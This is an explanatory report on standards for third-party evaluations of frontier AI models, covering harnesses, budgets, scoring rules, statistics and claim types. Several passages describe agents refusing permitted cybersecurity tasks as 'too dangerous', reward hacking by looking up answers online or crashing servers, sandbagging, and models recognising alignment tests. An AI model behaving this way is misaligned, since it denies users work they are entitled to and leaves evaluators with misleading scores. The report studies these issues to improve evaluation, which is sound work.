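# Reporting Standards for Third-Party Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

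## How an evaluation score is produced and reported

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, records what the model does, and calculates how often it succeeds. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, run such evaluations themselves. Third-party evaluators, which are private or governmental bodies outside the developer, also test the models and report on them. The result often reaches readers as a single number, such as a 62% success rate on a set of hacking challenges. That number depends partly on the model and partly on the evaluator's choices, most of which readers can't infer from the number.

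### The evaluators and their readers

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Four of them appear repeatedly in the public record.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. One of its measures is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. Donations pay for nearly all its work. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Apollo Research, another private organization, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want from the model. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024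 and became a public benefit corporation in 2026. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it now also makes a tool for monitoring coding agents.

The other two are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British science and technology department, tests models before and after release, and briefs policymakers. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and the autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The institute also writes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), so much of the world's testing runs on the same code.

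Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. By November 2026, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Evaluators still rely on its earlier work. *Best Practice*, a guide produced jointly by nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers them to CAISI's study of cheating by AI agents.

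Developers have the most immediate use for the results. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, its developer may train it to decline certain requests from the general public. If it lies or does things nobody asked for, the developer may disclose that or postpone the release. Governments want an independent check on companies' claims and early notice of new risks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, gives both reasons. It also says the science was then too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe. Businesses deciding whether to adopt a model are a growing audience. The public mostly sees these results second-hand, in the "system card" that a company issues with a new model. NPR found that these cards can contain few details about how the results were obtained. Some evaluators publish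 their full reports on their own sites.

### One test from start to finish

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail a modest test of how well a model performs cybersecurity tasks. The researchers come from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other institutions.

The tasks came from Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges drawn from four hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a target system or decode something to retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves it succeeded.

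A language model on its own only produces text, so the team gave it a harness, which many evaluators call a scaffold. A harness consists of the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retry rules that let a model carry out a task. The team used a simple one, a ReAct loop in an isolated Linux environment with a command line and a Python interpreter. In this loop, the model reasons about what to do and issues a command, the harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. The team told the model in its instructions that it was solving cybersecurity tasks, but not that it was being evaluated.

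The model's name alone does not identify what the evaluator tested. Dubois and colleagues switched reasoning on, but other evaluators may choose a lower reasoning setting or test a version without its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and blocks that developers add to prevent misuse. The International Network warns that companies that serve the same underlying model may run it with different context lengths, or with its parameters stored at lower precision, and so deliver materially different capabilities.

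The budget is the limit on the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), attempts, time or money a model may use on a task. Here it was 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with no cap on the number of actions or on clock time. The agent could also submit any number of flags, so a wrong guess used tokens but had no other penalty.

Many evaluators add a round of tuning before the final run to draw out capabilities that a model has but may not show under default settings. This is called elicitation, and it can be as simple as rewording an instruction that the model keeps misinterpreting. A team that tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later reports results on will overstate what the model can do on new ones. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to split the tasks, as a starting point, into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks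 at until the final run. In its early account, AISI also described writing down its methods, scoring rules and the expected form of its headline claims before it received the model.

Dubois and colleagues ran all 40 tasks ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. Each attempt produced a transcript, which is the full record of the model's reasoning, its commands and their outputs, and details such as token counts and error codes. A scorer then marked each attempt as a success or failure. For Cybench, the scorer can be a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the correct flag and return pass or fail. This comparison is easy to run and consistent, but it doesn't check how the agent got the string. When a task has no correct string to compare against, human experts mark the attempts, or a second language model marks them using a rubric written by experts. If a model does the marking,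 the evaluator should check a sample of its marks against human ones.

The last step combines the 400 passes and fails into one figure, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose a model solves each of the 40 tasks in exactly three of its ten runs. Its mean success rate is 30%. If a task counts as solved when any of the ten runs succeeds, a rule known as pass@10, the score is 100%. If a task counts only when most runs succeed, the score is zero. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The mean describes a typical attempt, pass@10 describes what someone could get by trying repeatedly and keeping a successful result, and the majority rule describes dependable performance.

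Scores in the actual test were lower than the team expected, so they read some of the transcripts. In several low-scoring attempts, the agent had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The scorer had recorded all of these as failures. The team then searched the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this caught only a few cases because models refuse in many ways.

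### Why agents made scores harder to read

Early evaluations mostly treated the model as a chatbot. The evaluator asked a question, the model answered, and a person or program graded the answer. Even in this simple setup, the wording of the question and the strictness of the grader could change a model's score, but few other things could.

An agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error fails the task, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. A harness that catches half of those errors and lets the model retry raises the figure to about 61%, with no change to the model. Real tasks are messier, since errors are not independent and models often recover by themselves, but catching and retrying errors still raises the success rate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*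 (2026) makes the same point about harnesses that preserve state and retry failed actions.

An agent with tools can pass a test in ways that a chatbot without them cannot. The more freely the agent can act, the more ways it has to pass, including some the test's designer never thought of. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, describe agents that used the internet to find published answers to hacking challenges, and others that crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

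Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several agents together, adds more sources of variance to the final result, and she called the situation "a mess." Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Cybench study, told the Associated Press that if an agent's job is to book a flight, a check on whether the booking exists may come back positive even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, which only the full set of steps would reveal. AISI increasingly publishes transcript analyses alongside its success rates. One reason, given in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, is that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering effort would have let the same model solve more tasks.

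### Three ways to count a doubtful attempt

Reviewers who read the transcripts find some attempts that are neither clean successes nor ordinary failures. In reward hacking, the model gets credit through a shortcut that the evaluator did not intend. In a refusal, the model declines the task or a safeguard blocks it. A broken task either cannot be solved as set or has a correct solution that the scorer marks wrong. The evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure or a success, or exclude it from both the numerator and the denominator of the score.

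In a hypothetical test of 100 attempts, a model solves 50 legitimately, passes 12 by reward hacking, refuses 10, fails 5 because the task is broken, and fails the other 23 in the ordinary way. The scorer, which registers only passes and failures, records 62 passes and 38 failures.

| Reward hacks (12) | Refusals (10) and broken tasks (5) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | Count as failures | 62/100 | 62% (raw score) |
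| Count as failures | Count as failures | 50/100 | 50% |
| Count as failures | Excluded | 50/85 | 59% |
| Excluded | Excluded | 50/73 | 68% |
| Count as successes | Excluded | 62/85 | 73% |

The same model, doing the same things, scores anywhere from 50% to 73% depending on the counting rule. The usual statistical error bars do not cover this variation because they account only for chance in the sample. For 50 successes in 100 independent attempts, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%, so a reader who saw only that interval would rule out a score of 73%.

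Each rule assumes something about what would have happened otherwise. Counting the 12 reward hacks as failures assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Excluding them also makes an assumption, that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest, which at 68% means solving about 8 of the 12. This is doubtful if models mostly take shortcuts on tasks they cannot otherwise solve, because exclusion then removes likely failures and raises the score. Refusals raise a similar problem, and the best rule for them depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know what the released product will do for an ordinary user should count refusals as failures. Someone worried about what the model could do without its safeguards should not, and would do better still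 to test a version that does not refuse.

The differences can be far larger in practice than in the invented case. When METR (2026) applied all three rules to reward hacking by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

Even the 50 "genuine" solutions are less certain than they look in the table. Some may reflect contamination, meaning that the model had access to the answer, or to information that gives it away, through training or during the test. Contamination during the test is usually visible in the transcript. For example, CAISI found three Cybench attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved the challenge with an answer from the web, and the commands were visible in the transcripts. A model that saw the answer in training does not need to look anything up, so its transcript may be indistinguishable from that of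 a model that worked the problem out. If 8 of the 50 solutions came from memory, the 59% in the table should be 49%, and the 100 transcripts might not reveal the error. The score could also understate the model's ability, because a few of the 23 ordinary failures could be sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

For readers to tell these scores apart, a report has to state what kind of claim the result is meant to support, which tasks were used, and the exact version of the model, including which safeguards were active. It also has to describe the harness, the budget, the elicitation work, the scorer, and the rule for combining repeated attempts. It has to give the number of attempts affected by reward hacking, refusals and broken tasks, and explain how the evaluator counted those attempts. A firm count may be impossible for contamination and sandbagging, so the report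 has to describe the evaluator's checks for them and the results. Finally, it has to state what access the evaluator had to the model, what ties the evaluator has to the developer, and whether the evaluator was free to publish its findings.

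## What claim a result is meant to support

A score of 62% on a set of hacking challenges could be evidence that a model can carry out attacks of a certain difficulty, that it is better at them than another model, or that its safeguards failed to stop it. A test may give good evidence for one of these claims but poor evidence for another. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to state which of three claims they designed the test to support.

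| Claim | How to run the test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can complete tasks of a given type when the setup draws out its strongest credible performance | Use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools, elicitation guidance, budget, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a credible proxy for the capability |
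| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another under a shared setup | Keep tasks, scoring and budget the same, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The shared tasks, tools, scoring, harness and budget, plus cost and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards hold up against a given kind of attack | Use the strongest credible attack available to the relevant adversary | The behaviour and safeguards tested, the elicitation strategy, the harness and the attacker's budget |

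Some evaluators tune a separate setup for each system and then compare the results. OpenAI asks them to label this a system-to-system comparison, because differences in the results may come as much from the tuning as from the models.

### Why one test rarely serves every claim

The argument for stating the claim a result is meant to support is that different claims need different test conditions, and each run has only one set. If so, a reader who sees a score without the claim may take it as evidence for something the evaluator did not test.

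OpenAI has a stake in the rules because it sells models that these evaluators test, but the practice of Britain's AISI independently supports the first premise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models released at different times by limiting each to 2.5 million tokens per task in a simple harness. AISI acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do, but without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

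A model that solves a task on the tight budget of a controlled comparison could presumably solve it on a larger one, so success is also evidence of capability. Failure is much weaker evidence of incapacity. Capability and safeguard tests conflict more directly, because refusals interfere with capability tests but are what safeguard tests measure. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reports on the two separately. It limits its robustness findings to prompt-based attacks and notes that safeguards offer little assurance once people host such a model themselves.

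Each run has only one set of conditions, but an evaluation can include many runs, and even a single long run can yield several results. AISI plots models' progress through a simulated attack against the number of tokens used, so a run with a limit of 100 million tokens also shows roughly how far the model would get with a limit of 10 million. The estimate is rough because a model that knows its limit may pace itself. An evaluation can therefore support several claims, as long as the report makes clear which runs bear on which claim.

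AISI also gives an example of a fully worded claim, estimating that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes AISI's setup, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble those in its suite. The phrase "a 16-minute time horizon" leaves out these conditions, so it sounds like a fixed property of the model.

### Low scores and ceilings

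One genuine success shows that a model can do something at least sometimes, but repeated failures may be due to the setup. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete the attack, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily make it bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. A later version (checkpoint) of the same model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That doesn't prove that the earlier version could have done it, but anyone who had assumed Mythos couldn't would have had to change their plans, even though no new model had come out.

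Small samples also weaken claims that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails 10 independent attempts out of 10, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 50 straight failures, the upper limit is about 6%, a rate that still matters if an attacker can keep trying.

Evaluators cannot simply avoid claiming that a model lacks a capability, because developers rely on such a claim when they release a model on the grounds that it falls below a danger threshold. OpenAI advises evaluators to push elicitation as far as feasible and, if performance is still rising at that point, to call the result a lower bound. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own risk policy treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, since someone may find a better method later. An evaluator can therefore defensibly claim only that the model had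 not succeeded by a certain date, with a certain amount of elicitation effort.

Readers can also mistake a standardised comparison for a measure of maximum capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and thinks its setup slightly underestimates their maximum capability. The lag is a relative measure under that setup, and a defender who treated it as the models' limit might underestimate an attacker who had built a harness around one of them. AISI could not tell from the step counts alone whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better harness might well fix the planning problem but would probably help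 less with the missing skill.

### A controlled comparison: Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the most cyber-capable US models.

The institutes kept the tasks fixed. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark, a model must write working attacks for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with a standard limit of 100 million tokens. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The comparison of capability is fair because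 safeguards held neither side back, but the results do not show how the US products available to the public would perform.

Most of the figures below come from the assessment, but the US average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
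| Exploits that achieved arbitrary code execution | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of "The Last Ones" | not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The most severe outcome in the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, so its 32% must come from lesser milestones, such as reproducing a crash.

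The results support ranking Kimi K3 well below the leading US models and somewhat above GLM-5.2 on these tasks. An eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 on 41 tasks would be weak evidence alone, but the models ranked in the same order on the network attack. The one full completion also supports the claim that Kimi K3, given initial access, can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. That claim does not extend to actively defended networks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

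The score of 0 out of 41 does not support a claim that the model is unable to succeed. Even if chance were the only source of error, the score would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar vulnerabilities. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reports tests run by the security company Irregular, also found no verified solves on its hardest suite, though the model made meaningful progress there.

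The published assessment falls short of OpenAI's list for a controlled comparison because it doesn't name the harness or give the token budget for ExploitBench. CAISI gave both for the agent benchmarks in its May evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In that evaluation, CAISI also cautioned that its scores on one popular coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. Its scores are comparable with each other but not necessarily with scores from elsewhere.

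The joint assessment also places Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber capability. CAISI's method, adapted from exam design, gives each model a single ability level and each task a difficulty level, and predicts success from the gap between them. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's level from ExploitBench alone and the other models' levels from a wider range of cyber tasks, so they gave Kimi K3 a larger margin of error. That margin accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better at, say, attacking websites than attacking browsers, because the method assumes a single ability.

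### These tasks, or tasks like them

Most readers want to know how a model would do on vulnerabilities similar to those 41 browser vulnerabilities, which is a different claim with a different margin of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls performance on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy".

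The formulas in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, show how the two come apart. Suppose an evaluator asks *n* questions and runs each one *K* times. The variance of the average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is

*D*/*n* + *R*/(*nK*)

where *D* is how much the model's success rate varies from question to question, and *R* is how much its results vary between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy the *D* term drops out, because the questions are fixed. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so *D* is 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard errors are as follows (a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way).

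| Runs per question | Standard error on these 100 questions | Standard error on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 points |

More runs can remove all the uncertainty about accuracy on these questions, but reducing the last 2.9 points requires adding new questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that a form of regression can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, but it requires extra assumptions.

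Statisticians disagree about whether the default target should be accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or the underlying ability. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed benchmark as the right target when the aim is to compare two models on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that people usually care about the underlying ability, so the uncertainty must include the chance involved in which questions were drawn. For third-party evaluations Wang's view seems better, since a government reading about known vulnerabilities is mostly worried about future ones. Neither target covers tasks of a different sort, such as attacks on well-defended networks.

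*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which yields a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. ISED describes this as the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions, which slightly overstates what the interval covers. Intervals calculated this way contain the model's true accuracy 95% of the time, but the score on a second test of the same size would fall within the first interval only about five times in six.

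ISED then gives the example of a second model that scores 87 and notes that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think it better. That conclusion is right for 100 questions, but the evaluator should reach it by calculating an interval for the difference, not by checking for overlap. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 5 points. The 4-point lead then has an interval of roughly −6 to +14 points, which includes zero.

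If two models score 83% and 87% on 800 questions each, their 95% confidence intervals are about 80.4% to 85.6% and 84.7% to 89.3%. These intervals overlap, yet the interval for the difference is 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap compares the 4-point difference with the sum of the two margins of error, 2.6 and 2.3 points, which is 4.9. But independent errors partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is only 3.5 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, includes the belief that overlapping intervals mean the difference is not significant.

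Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the interval further, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose that, of 100 shared questions, both models solve 78, neither solves 8, only the first solves 5, and only the second solves 9. The totals are still 83 and 87, but the questions on which the models agree cancel out, so the interval for the difference shrinks to about −3 to +11 points. Wang's rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, gives nearly the same answer.

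Even so, one run on 100 questions cannot separate these two models. In the most favourable case, they disagree on four questions and the second model wins all four, but if the models were equally good, one of them would still win all four one time in eight. At the rates in the example, a 4-point lead would become statistically significant at around 330 questions if both models answer the same ones, or 610 per model if they answer different ones. Averaging several answers to each question can also help. On a 164-question coding benchmark, Wang calculates that distinguishing models that score around 50% takes an 11-point gap without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Readers cannot work out a paired interval from two total scores, so the evaluator has to publish the interval or the results for each question.

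### Claims outside OpenAI's three types

Some evaluations measure a model's tendency to do things nobody asked for, such as deceiving its user. OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves these propensity claims open. It notes that a harness that supports longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to watch for.

Strong elicitation is poorly suited to measuring propensity. It is meant to reveal the most a model can do, while a propensity is how often the model does something, and pushing the model towards a behaviour changes that frequency. The evaluator needs situations that resemble real use and a model that behaves as it would outside a test. It is hard to establish that the model is behaving this way. When Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at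 least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test.

Measuring a change in propensity may be easier than measuring its level. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses paired comparisons, and compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much difference chance alone produces. It also uses equivalence tests, which support a claim of "no meaningful change" only if the whole confidence interval falls within limits set beforehand. An evaluator therefore can't establish that claim just by running a test too small to detect anything.

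In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) sort claims into five types, based on what each claim asserts and what an outsider would need to check it. OpenAI's three types are based on the test conditions a claim needs. The last column below matches the five types to OpenAI's three.

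| Claim type and example | What an outsider needs | Nearest type in OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Safeguard robustness, if the prompts amount to a strong attack |
| Alignment reduction: training cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training configuration, reward model, evaluation pipeline, original model | Controlled comparison, but of a propensity |
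| Red-team summary: outside testers found no help with mass-casualty weapons above a threshold | Protocol, threshold and reasons for it, scope of the test set | Capability, as a claim of inability |
| Controllability: the model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its rules | The attempts, the rules, scoring rubric, model version | Safeguard robustness |
| Risk summary: the model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | None |

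The risk summary has no counterpart because no single test could support it. It is a judgement based on many results and a view about how much risk is acceptable. Vishwarupe and colleagues call such claims normative, as opposed to descriptive claims such as a benchmark score. They count a claim as normative if the paper uses it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. "Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32" is descriptive, while "Kimi K3 is safe to release" would be normative and would need much more evidence than the step count. They propose that each paper list its safety claims, the scope of each and the materials needed to check it. This would catch conclusions that are much broader than the sound tests behind them, a problem OpenAI's scheme can miss.

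### Choosing the claim after seeing the result

A sceptic could object that stating the claim does little good if the evaluator can choose it after seeing the results. The evaluator could then label a disappointing score "a controlled comparison under a limited budget" and an impressive one "capability under strong elicitation". Both labels might be accurate and still mislead readers.

The standard solution in other sciences is preregistration. Before seeing any results, researchers record the claim, the tasks, the conditions, the scoring and exclusion rules, and the result that would count against the claim. The usual error calculations depend on something like this because they assume nobody steered the analysis towards a preferred answer.

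The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI states that it committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. That makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, although outsiders can verify such a commitment only if the evaluator publishes it, or deposits it with someone independent, before testing starts.

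The advance record should include the wording of the headline claim as well as the thresholds, because the headline can still change when only the thresholds are fixed. Samadi describes how OpenAI assessed the persuasiveness of GPT-4o against preregistered thresholds. Voice was rated low risk and text only marginally crossed into medium, but the scorecard heading was simply "Medium". An evaluator can still report findings it had not planned to look for, which will be common with AI agents, but it should label them as exploratory and test them on fresh tasks before making a firm claim.

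## Harness and budget

AISI assumed a particular harness and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task in its 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing either can move a score by more than the gap between a model and its successor.

### What belongs to the harness

An agent test has four parts. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The task environment is what the agent acts on, such as the servers and files of a simulated company network. The scorer decides whether an attempt succeeded. The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment and passes the model's final answer to the scorer. OpenAI's definition of the harness includes the parts listed earlier, such as tools and retry rules, and any validators that check the model's work along the way.

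Evaluators can distinguish the harness from the environment by asking what would remain if they swapped in a different agent program. In a hacking challenge, the vulnerable server would remain, so it belongs to the environment. The tool that sends the model's commands to that server would be replaced along with the agent program, so it is part of the harness.

The harness also ends the attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists four triggers: the agent's judgement that it has finished, a step limit, a timeout and a cost cap. The last three are budget limits, and how much the agent can do within them depends on how the harness uses the budget.

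A harness can also be incompatible with the scorer. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, two harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the scorer used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the scorer then crashed, so those attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the models' coding ability.

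### How a harness changes what a model completes

A model's tools limit what it can do. A model that can't run code can't test an exploit, however well it understands the flaw. Once a model has the tools it needs, more may add little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three harnesses that programmers use for real work: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while the other two add tools for searching and editing files. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, Claude Opus 5's result on 45 hard coding tasks changed by at most one task. Removing only the command line made just as little difference.

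Retry rules determine whether a small fault ends the attempt. Every harness limits the length of a single model response, and a model that reasons at length will sometimes hit that limit. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. When Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, was run on a set of 445 tasks, 34 OpenCode attempts ended on a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on these tasks. Raising the limit seemed to recover some of the lost tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

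Memory features, such as to-do lists and notes, help an agent keep track of a long job, but they can also lead it to stick to a bad plan. METR (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, wrote a four-step plan, discovered only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history of the attempt at every step. When the history outgrows the window, the harness has to stop or discard material unless it uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary of what the task still needs, such as passwords found and routes already tried. The attempt can then continue, but the summary may leave out something that matters later.

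mini-SWE-agent has no compaction. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hard tasks, 11 of its attempts in one run overflowed the context window, while the other two harnesses lost at most one attempt that way. Most of the overflows came on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses, so compaction would have rescued few of them. It matters more where the model could still have succeeded. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performs better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish, when the harness uses compaction. A test of GPT-5.5 without it would understate the model's ability on long attacks.

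Compaction also allows more steps on the same token budget. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the budget counts every token sent to the model, including repeats. mini-SWE-agent opens every call with about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens would allow about 70 steps. Claude Code's opening text is 16,600 tokens, so the same budget would allow 56. If compaction held the history to an average of 20,000 tokens, a harness with the shorter opening could take about 120 steps. Without compaction, doubling the number of steps uses nearly four times as many tokens once the history is long.

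### How much a change of harness moves a score

The best-known large effect of a harness comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares models and harnesses. CORE-Bench, one of its benchmarks, asks an agent to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The HAL team originally used its own harness, CORE-Agent, for every model. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, and the team confirmed it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The results on the 45-task hard version, converted from percentages to tasks solved, were as follows.

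| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 (42%) | 35 (78%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 (44%) | 28 (62%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 (33%) | 21 (47%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 (51%) | 19 (42%) |

Claude Code was also cheaper for Opus 4.5. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists $87 for the Claude Code run and $169 for the other, which works out to about $2.50 and $8.90 per solved task.

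Changing the harness raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. The team then checked the model's answers in Claude Code by hand and corrected the scoring, which added another 17 points. Reports often give the resulting 95% as the final score.

The 16-task gain is far too large to be chance, but the four-task drop for Opus 4.1 could be. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on their own 45 hard tasks, about six tasks typically switched between pass and fail. HAL ran each combination in the table once. The team doesn't know what caused the gain, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

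*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports other large score gaps between harnesses on the same leaderboard. On a 50-task coding benchmark, GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-Agent, a harness built for coding, and 12% with HAL's general-purpose harness.

Other studies find much smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven models through their three harnesses and found that no harness was consistently best. On the hard tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of task outcomes, the same as rerunning the test, while changing the model altered 26%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between models across many benchmarks was about five times the spread between harnesses.

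The two sets of results are compatible. The small effects mostly come from comparisons between mature harnesses that suit the work, and the large ones from comparisons in which one harness fits the task or the model badly. An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in particular pairings of model and harness. *ShellBench* (2026) tested eleven recent models in five harnesses and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its average across the five. Knowing that a harness is good in general is therefore not enough to tell whether it suited the model under test.

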